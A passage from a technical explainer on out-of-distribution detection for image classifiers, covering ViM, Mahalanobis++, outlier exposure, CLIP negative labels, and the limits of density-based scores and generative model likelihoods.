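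4. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual. This puts it on the same scale as the logits.
5. Add the result to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the OOD score.

Suppose the training images have an average maximum logit of 10 and an average residual of 5, so $\alpha = 2$. Two inputs both have an energy score of 10, so the energy detector can't tell them apart. One has a residual of 4, so its extra logit is 8 and the unknown class has a probability of 12%. The other has a residual of 8, so its extra logit is 16 and the unknown class has a probability of 99.8%.

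The ranking depends only on $\alpha$ times the residual minus the energy score, so ViM is in effect a weighted sum of two detectors. On an ImageNet classifier of the ResNet family, it had a higher AUROC than either of them on all four outlier sets that Wang and colleagues used:

| AUROC | Textures | Plants (iNaturalist) | Average of four outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81% | 84% | 78% |
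| Residual alone | 98% | 77% | 84% |
| Mahalanobis | 97% | 86% | 87% |
| ViM | 99% | 89% | 91% |

ViM gains least when outliers have small residuals. The plant images had the smallest average residual of the four sets (4.65, against 8.16 for textures), and ReAct outperformed ViM on them, with an AUROC of 91%. On a vision transformer pre-trained on a much larger collection of images, ViM and Mahalanobis had almost equal average AUROCs, at 96.2% and 96.0%.

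### When the Gaussian assumption fails

The Mahalanobis detector's results vary widely between networks, even between equally good classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an outlier set from *In or Out?* (2023) that its makers checked for ImageNet objects. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% classification accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while a ViT with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 31.3%.

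Müller and Hein attribute the gap to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with a thousand dimensions, the deviations in individual dimensions average out, so vectors of the same class should have nearly the same length. The ViT's vectors roughly fit this pattern. In the SwinV2, lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both within and between classes. The classes also differed much more in their spread, which violates the assumption of a shared covariance.

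As a result, a vector's length affects its distance. In the SwinV2, short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances and long ones had large distances, whether the image was ID or not. Müller and Hein showed this by changing only the length of the outliers' vectors. The detector caught every outlier when the lengths were doubled and none when they were halved. It even accepted a vector of zeros as ID. A likely reason is that some classes have short vectors, with means near the origin, while classes with long, scattered vectors inflate the shared covariance, so any point near the origin is a small distance from some class.

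Images with little in them, such as a plain black square, tend to produce short vectors. This explains why the detector accepts some synthetic images that should be easy to reject. The SwinV2 accepted more than 10% of the images in ten of the 17 kinds tested.

Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the same rescaling for a slightly different reason. Sun and colleagues observed that outliers have shorter vectors than ID images, but Müller and Hein found that natural outliers such as NINCO's often have longer ones, and that it is mainly noise and blank images that have short ones. Neither a short nor a long vector is therefore a good sign that an input is unfamiliar.

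Rescaling lowered the SwinV2's FPR@95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the number of failed synthetic tests from ten to zero. Müller and Hein then repeated the comparison on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the FPR@95 on NINCO for four of them and the average for all 44:

| Network | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
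|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 38.3% | 57.2% | 50.4% | 58.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.2% | 67.7% | 38.1% | 31.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 30.7% | 38.7% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 27.7% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.7% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 58.2% | 61.0% |
| Average of 44 | 58.6% | 61.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% |

The 18.4% for ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, was the best result of any method on any network tested. That detector still accepts nearly one NINCO outlier in five, and with Mahalanobis++ the average network accepts more than two in five. Rescaling also lowers the average for the relative distance to 43.2%, so the subtraction no longer improves the average result after rescaling.

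Averaged over five outlier sets, the rescaling helped 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the mean FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It worsened results for a ResNet-50 and two ViTs, including the one in the table. Both ViTs were trained with augreg, a tuned mix of image augmentation and regularisation that gives vectors of nearly equal length even without rescaling. Another ViT, fine-tuned differently from the same pre-trained network, classified slightly better, but its FPR@95 on NINCO was 69.8% without rescaling. Classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the features suit the detector.

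Rescaling also spreads the false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold at 95%, the SwinV2's detector wrongly flagged ImageNet test images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling and from 728 after it. If the shared covariance fitted every class equally well, the false alarms would be spread over all the classes.

*MahaVar* (2026) builds on the rescaled distance but uses the distances to all the class means, whereas earlier detectors keep only the smallest. The smallest distance is often much smaller than the others, and the variance across classes reflects the size of this gap.

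### Which feature spaces suit the detector

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, studied many pre-trained vision transformers to find measurements that need only ID data and predict whether a network's features suit the Mahalanobis distance. Two of these measurements worked well together.

The local dimensionality $m$ is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. For a feature vector $z$, with $r_j$ the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

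$$m(z) = \frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\big(r_k / r_j\big)}$$

with $k = 50$, averaged over the dataset. If the data lie along a line, the distances grow steadily from one neighbour to the next, and $m$ comes out near 1. In many dimensions most neighbours are about equally far away, so the logarithms are close to zero and $m$ is large.

The other measurement is the spectral slope $s$, which describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, sorted from largest to smallest. If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, $s$ is about −0.01.

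Across networks, a low product $m|s|$ went with a low FPR@95 for plain, relative and overall Mahalanobis distance. Neither $m$ nor $|s|$ was enough by itself to predict FPR@95. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off: if the data spread in few directions locally, the classes have to be very compact for outliers to stand out, but if the data spread in many, outliers have more ways to deviate and the classes can be looser. Classification accuracy was again a poor predictor of detection performance, even between networks whose accuracies differed by more than ten points.

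They also replaced the choice between rescaling and not rescaling with a continuous setting $\beta$:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the vectors are unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length 1, as in Mahalanobis++. Values in between reduce the differences in length without removing them. At $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, vectors of length 16 and 4 shrink to lengths 4 and 2. A negative $\beta$ increases the differences.

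To choose $\beta$ without outliers, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ on ID data for $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and pick the value at the curve's most pronounced peak or trough. For most networks this is a peak, even though a low product is the good sign when comparing different networks. They acknowledge that the pattern within one network need not match the pattern across networks, so the rule is justified mainly by how well it works in practice.

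Their explanation concerns how much the scores of ID images vary. A Mahalanobis score is the squared length of the deviation from the mean, multiplied by a factor that depends on the deviation's direction. In the two-dimensional example, (3, 0) scores $9 \times 0.25$ and (0, 2) scores $4 \times 4$. Changing $\beta$ changes how much both the squared length and the factor vary between ID images. But a formula built from $m$, $|s|$ and the curvature of the variances followed this variation only moderately well, with a median rank correlation of 0.54 within networks (1 is perfect agreement).

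The gain from tuning $\beta$ was small. Over twelve transformers and five outlier sets, the average FPR@95 was 37.2% without rescaling, 36.0% with full rescaling and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The chosen $\beta$ beat both alternatives on seven of the twelve transformers. Tuning was most useful as protection against harmful rescaling. On a large ViT, full rescaling raised the FPR@95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 25.3%. On a network from the CLIP family, which learns from images paired with text, full rescaling lowered the FPR@95 from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the chosen $\beta$ lowered it to 26.4%. The best $\beta$ for a network also changed with the outlier set, so no value chosen from ID data alone can be best for every kind of outlier.

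## Does it help to give the detector examples or names of outliers?

The detectors described so far use only ID data, and their best settings often depend on which outliers they encounter. A developer who has some outliers, or can guess what they will be, can train the classifier on examples. With a model that links images to text, a list of the outliers' names can be enough.

### Outlier exposure

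In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues introduced outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a supplied set of outliers. For a classifier with $N$ classes, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the standard training loss, an average over labelled ID images that shrinks as the model gives the correct class $y$ a higher probability. The second is an average over the outliers $x'$, which need no labels, and it is smallest when the model gives all $N$ classes the same probability. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

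Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives an aeroplane image 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog". The image's loss is about 1.5, compared with a minimum of 0.69 at 50% each. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_i - 1/N$, which is +0.45 for "cat" and −0.45 for "dog". A training step therefore lowers the "cat" logit and raises the "dog" logit by the same amount. After enough steps, the image's MSP approaches 50%, and a threshold can flag the image as an outlier.

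The outliers used in training must differ from those used in testing, or the test is ordinary classification. Hendrycks and colleagues took already trained CIFAR classifiers and trained them for ten more passes with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every CIFAR image from it. The text classifiers saw sentences from Wikipedia. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, so that classification accuracy barely changed, and then tested on outliers from other datasets:

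| Classifier trained on | AUROC of MSP | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Photographs of places | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The choice of outliers mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Another source of outliers was a generative network, trained alongside the classifier to produce images near the classifier's decision boundaries. These images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, whereas real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

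The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPR of 78.5% with 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers and 85.1% with 30, and adding more classes barely helped. Cutting the web photographs to 50,000 made almost no difference.

The outliers also need to resemble the training data in ways unrelated to content. Without some cleaning of the Wikipedia sentences, the text classifiers could identify the outliers by superficial cues, and they then detected new outliers less well. The CIFAR classifiers had an advantage because their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the original source of the CIFAR images. These outliers shared the size and style of the ID images and differed mainly in content.

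Training outliers can help even when they are completely different from the outliers used for testing. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, yet its AUROC on emoji-like icons rose from 96.4% to 99.8%, though this was an easy case with little room for improvement.

### Margins and synthetic outliers

Outlier exposure also works on models that have no classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a model that estimates how probable an image is under its training data, CIFAR-10. It assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%. They then trained it with a margin loss, which penalises the model unless an outlier's negative log-probability exceeds an ID image's by at least the number of pixels. The AUROC rose to 75.8%.

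Liu and colleagues, who proposed the energy score, apply a similar idea to it. They add two penalties to the standard classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\; m_{\text{in}} - S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\; S_{\text{energy}}(x') - m_{\text{out}})^2\big]$$

An ID image is penalised only if its energy score is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier only if its score is above $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of 10 and 5, the CIFAR-10 image that scored 11.19 has no penalty. The house-number image that scored 7.11 has a penalty of $2.11^2$, or about 4.5, and training pushes its score down towards 5. The energy penalties directly control the overall height of the logits, which outlier exposure and the standard loss leave uncontrolled.

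If no real outliers are available, a method can make them up in feature space. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this during training:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, as in the Mahalanobis detector.
2. Draw many random vectors from each Gaussian and keep only the least probable ones. These are the virtual outliers.
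3. Pass them through the last layer to get their energy scores.
4. Add a loss that trains the network to separate these scores from those of real training images.

Generating feature vectors is much easier than generating realistic images. But the Gaussians determine where the virtual outliers lie, and these outliers can't help detect an object whose features coincide with those of a known class.

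In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from VOS. Its AUROC on near-OOD images was within 0.2 points of the plain energy score's for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Its largest gain on far-OOD images was about 1.5 points, on CIFAR-100. A later method, NPOS, drops the Gaussian assumption and also changes how the network learns its features. On ImageNet-200, its far-OOD AUROC of 94.5% was one of the best, but its near-OOD AUROC of 79.4% was below the MSP's 83.3%.

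### Where training on outliers stops helping

Zhang and colleagues also tested outlier exposure with real images, keeping the training and test outlier classes separate. They used 597 ImageNet classes as training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers, and the 800 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-200 for the ImageNet-200 classifiers.

| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD: MSP | Near-OOD: outlier exposure | Far-OOD: MSP | Far-OOD: outlier exposure |
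|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The gains on CIFAR are substantial, but on ImageNet-200 the near-OOD gain is small and far-OOD detection gets slightly worse. ASH reached 93.9% on the same far-OOD images without using any outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test outliers resemble it. One of the two near-OOD test sets for the CIFAR classifiers was Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet, like the training outliers. Resemblance doesn't explain all of the improvement, because far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 also rose by five points, on digits, textures and scenes that look little like the 597 outlier classes.

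They did not test the method on the full ImageNet, because they could not easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a study from the universities of Hong Kong and Oxford, tested it at that scale. In the study's CIFAR-10 tests, outlier exposure was almost perfect, with an average AUROC of 98.6% over six outlier sets, compared with 93.4% for the MSP of an ordinarily trained network. Adding ReAct to the exposed network lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit from 98.6% to 86.9%.

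The larger test used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on collections of bird species, cars and aircraft. It used held-out classes as test outliers and the maximum logit as the score. Ordinary training gave an average AUROC of 84.1%. Outlier exposure lowered this to 80.8% with photographs of places as training outliers, and to 71.1% with YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. Training with the places photographs raised the AUROC slightly on ImageNet, from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier held-out classes, but lowered it from 88.3% to 79.2% on birds.

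The study's explanation is that the training outliers for CIFAR-10 happened to resemble the test outliers, while those for the larger datasets did not. It compared the distributions of the largest activation in the network's last block for each group of images. The distributions for training and test outliers were close on CIFAR-10 and further apart on the larger datasets. This evidence is only a correlation. Another possible cause is that millions of unsorted web photographs must include many birds, cars and other known objects, so the loss may have trained the network to be uncertain about its own classes.

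Training on outliers can also reduce classification accuracy. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using the same 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. They measured classification accuracy under covariate shift, using pictures of CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure lowered this accuracy by more than 10%. It improved detection on most of their semantic-shift tests but not on handwritten digits.

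Their explanation is that the loss trains the network to be uncertain over a very wide range of inputs, including some familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. This problem is hard to detect from ordinary test accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 95.1% to 94.6%, although Li and colleagues describe a significant drop there too. For anyone who wants a blurry dog classified as a dog, better detection of new objects may not be worth the lower accuracy on familiar objects that look different.

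### An extra class for everything else

A more obvious approach is to add an "unseen" class to the classifier, train it on outliers, and use that class's probability as the OOD score. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well than training the classifier to give outliers equal probabilities across the known classes.

Li and colleagues tested how far such a class generalises. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class, and then showed it the remaining classes. They used the language model BERT to measure how similar each new class's name was to the names of the training classes. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

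This test is harsh because it uses only two outlier classes. Going from 10 to 30 outlier classes clearly helped in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, and a broader "unseen" class would probably have caught more outliers here. But hamsters would still be hard to reject unless the training outliers included small animals. Li and colleagues argue that the examples must represent the outliers the system will meet, which is often unrealistic in settings such as driving, where each surprise is different.

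### Names instead of pictures

Image-text models such as CLIP allow a cheaper approach. They turn an image and a phrase into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a cat lies near the words "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, the model compares its vector with those of the class names and needs no training on the classes. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the similarity of image $x$ to name $t$ is

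$$a(x,t) = \exp\big(h(x)^\top t/\tau\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the image vector and $\tau$ is a temperature, usually 0.01. MCM (maximum concept matching), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies softmax to the class names $t_1, \dots, t_N$ and takes the largest probability:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{a(x,t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} a(x,t_j)}$$

MCM is the MSP with class names in place of a trained last layer, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the class names are "cat" and "dog". A picture of a cat has a similarity $h(x)^\top t$ of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.27 to "dog", and a picture of a fox has 0.25 and 0.22. The gap between the two similarities is 0.03 for both pictures, so both get an MCM score of 95%.

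NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a list of negative labels $\hat t_1, \dots, \hat t_M$, names of things that are not among the classes. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the real classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x,t_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x,t_i) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

Suppose we add "fox" as a negative label, with a similarity of 0.24 to the cat picture and 0.30 to the fox picture. The cat picture then scores 99.8% and the fox picture 0.7%. Without "fox" on the list, the fox picture's score would depend on how well other negative labels matched it.

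The original method takes its negative labels from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and keeps the words least similar to the class names. A picture of a real class is therefore unlikely to match a negative label. This selection also removes the names of close lookalikes, which are the hardest outliers to detect.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much the list matters. Their outliers are 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its thousand classes. They tested eight image-text models with different lists of negative labels:

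| Negative labels | Number of labels | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores for each model) | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories written by a language model (EOE) | 500 | 70.2% |
| Lookalikes of each class written by a language model | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| WordNet and lookalikes together | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
| True names of the outliers | 522 | 13.8% |

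The WordNet list helped little, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues used a list length that beat the method's default on these same images for seven of the eight models. For two models it was worse than using no negative labels. The lookalike list came from asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and removing any that were ImageNet classes. It beat the WordNet and EOE lists on every model. With 655 images, the margin of error on a single FPR@95 is just under 4 points, so the 16-point gap between the WordNet and lookalike lists is well beyond chance, but the last 0.2 points are too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

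With the lookalike list, the best result came from SigLIP2-g, one of the largest models tested, which accepted 51.3% of the outliers. The best ordinary classifier and detector, a network with 6.7 billion parameters combined with the relative version of Mahalanobis++, accepted 64.4%. Given the true names, SigLIP2-g accepted only 6.0%.

A detector could not use the true names in practice, because nobody would know them in advance. But the results with them show that the models' image vectors already contain enough information to separate most of these outliers from the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding the right names. Part of the gap may also come from the list of true names being much shorter than the lookalike list. Each irrelevant label can take some similarity away from an ID image, which lowers its score and forces a looser threshold.

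Naming outliers can therefore help a lot when developers know roughly what the outliers will be. The developers of an app that identifies edible mushrooms, for example, could list the poisonous species that grow in the same region. For unexpected inputs, the list is a guess, and which list works best depends on the outliers. Adding the WordNet labels to the list of lookalikes didn't help on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but on NINCO and some other outlier sets, the combined list worked better than either one alone.

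## Do these scores measure whether an input is out-of-distribution?

Almost every detector described so far uses a proxy for unfamiliarity. Output scores such as the MSP measure how strongly the classifier favours some label, and feature scores such as the Mahalanobis distance measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues argue that neither quantity shows whether an input came from a different distribution, and that a better formula can't remove the resulting errors.

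The mismatch comes from training. A classifier trained on cars and trucks develops features that separate cars from trucks, because those features lower its loss. It doesn't have to learn features that separate trucks from dogs. If an image of a dog happens to have the features the network uses to recognize trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck, even though dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart.

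### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the outliers. The network classified its three classes with 95% accuracy, but the feature vectors of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Logits are computed from the same features, so output scores can't recover a difference that the features don't contain.

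A three-class network is an extreme case, since separating ImageNet's thousand classes takes many more features. For ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with the features available. They trained a linear classifier on the feature vectors of ID images and outliers, then measured its AUROC on held-out vectors. This figure serves as a ceiling because a real detector has no outliers to train on. It was clearly below 100% for ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's thousand. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some of the outliers that a linear classifier's flat boundary misses.

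Actual detectors scored well below this ceiling, partly because only a few directions in feature space separate a given set of outliers from the ID images. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance, which sums over all directions, using only the directions in which ID images and outliers, taken together, vary the most. They tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and kept the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier.

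Selecting directions this way requires examples of the outliers, and the selection doesn't transfer to other outliers. On one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to find the useful directions from in-distribution data alone, but on the transformers they did about as well as or worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

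### Uncertain labels on familiar inputs

Another problem with output scores is that a classifier can have good reason to be uncertain about an ID image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ID images with more than one valid label. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other ID images, and output scores separated the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

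The opposite error, high confidence on an outlier, was also common. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks nearly as confidently as it labelled real trucks. On ImageNet networks, output scores were close to chance at detecting the "striped" category of a texture collection. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, the MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit and the energy score also had averages above 60%.

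Li and colleagues report similar failures in language. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID sentence pairs, detectors using output scores also accepted at least 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. This is weaker evidence than the image tests because SNLI uses the same three labels. It is therefore a covariate shift, and accepting its pairs is a mistake only if the model misclassifies them.

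### Ensembles and larger networks

One possible remedy is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Suppose two cat-and-dog classifiers see an aeroplane. One gives "cat" 95%, the other gives "dog" 95%, and the average is 50% each. Two classifiers that see a blurry cat might both give 50% for each label. The averaged MSP is 50% in both cases, so it can't tell the aeroplane from the blurry cat. Disagreement can, because total uncertainty splits into two parts:

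$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p$ is one network's output, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over networks, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction and 0.29 bits for a 95/5 one. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both images. For the blurry cat, all of it is aleatoric, because each network is uncertain by itself. For the aeroplane, 0.29 bits are aleatoric and 0.71 are epistemic, because the networks disagree.

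Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of ID data. With unlimited data, only one setting of the network's parameters would remain plausible, so the disagreement between plausible settings would vanish, even on OOD inputs. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The layer used features from a ResNet-18 to classify images as aeroplanes, dogs or trucks. As the number of training images grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

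They extend the argument to ensembles without an experiment, and it is less convincing there. Enough varied data will fully determine the weights of one linear layer. But a full network can have many parameter settings that give the same predictions on every ID image and different predictions on an aeroplane, and more ID images would not rule them out.

Larger networks trained on more data reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest a DINOv2 model, which is a vision transformer pre-trained without labels on an internet-scale image collection. Even with that model's features, the linear classifier trained on both ID images and outliers fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six real detectors scored lower still. Adding a feature score to an output score helped on textures for some networks but gave no clear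 advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

### Why the density of the data is not enough

A detector could avoid classifiers altogether by modelling the distribution of the training data and flagging improbable inputs. Let $p(x)$ be the density of ID inputs at $x$, $q(x)$ the density of outliers, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are outliers. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

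This probability rises with the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. The density $p(x)$ supplies only half of the ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with one-dimensional data, where ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The ID density is the same at 2 and −2, so by that measure they are equally familiar. The ratio of outlier density to ID density, $q/p$, equals $e^{2x-2}$, which is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If half the inputs are outliers, an input of 2 has an 88% chance of being one, and an input of −2 has a 0.25% chance.

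The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random outlier $O$ as less familiar than a random ID value $I$. A detector that treats larger values as less familiar does this when $O - I$ is positive. This difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 92.1\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that uses the ID density ranks the pair correctly when $O^2 > I^2$, or $(O-I)(O+I) > 0$. The sum and the difference are independent, and each is positive with probability 92.1%, so they have the same sign with probability $0.921^2 + 0.079^2 = 85.5\%$. The exact ID density is therefore a worse detector than $x$ itself.

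Ranking by $x$ has its own weakness, because it works only if the outliers lie to the right. The table shows what happens to the two detectors when the outliers move:

| Distribution of outliers | AUROC, ranking by ID density | AUROC, ranking by $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ | 85.5% | 92.1% |
| Half $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, half $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ | 85.5% | 50% |
| $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.01)$, a tight cluster at the centre | 6.3% | 50% |

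The density is the better score when outliers lie on both sides of the ID values. When outliers are packed into the middle, where ID values are most common, the density ranks nearly all of them as more familiar than the ID values. No score avoids this dependence on where the outliers lie. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which outliers matter.

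A density also depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a brightness value $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so 0.1 and 0.9 look equally familiar. If a camera stores $x^2$ instead, the density is 5 for the first value and 0.56 for the second, so the brighter one looks nine times less familiar. The ratio $q/p$ does not change, because the same factor multiplies both densities.

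A density also doesn't separate the differences that matter from those that don't. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captured the breeds perfectly would give every dog a far lower density than any cat. A model that only distinguished cats from dogs would be more useful for detecting other animals.

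Li and colleagues found the same tradeoff between fit and detection on real features. The Mahalanobis detector is in effect a density model with one Gaussian per class. When they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores the shape of the data, the model fitted ImageNet features less and less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### Generative models that rate outliers as more likely

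Generative models learn the distribution of images, and some can compute the density of any image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that such models often assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. The paper used Glow, a normalizing flow, which converts an image into random noise by reversible steps and computes the density from the result. The standard measure is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

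| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |
| House numbers | House numbers | 2.06 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of object and animal pictures, assigned much higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. Models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers, and two other kinds of generative model assigned higher likelihood to the outliers. The effect appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

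For a simplified type of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain part of the effect by the means and variances of the datasets. For example, suppose each of the 3,072 values in an ID image follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and each value in an outlier follows $\mathcal{N}(0,0.25)$. The outliers lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, like the tight cluster in the one-dimensional table. Their log-likelihood under the ID distribution is therefore about 0.54 bits per dimension higher on average. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images also tend to get higher densities, and that correcting the score for complexity made the models competitive detectors.

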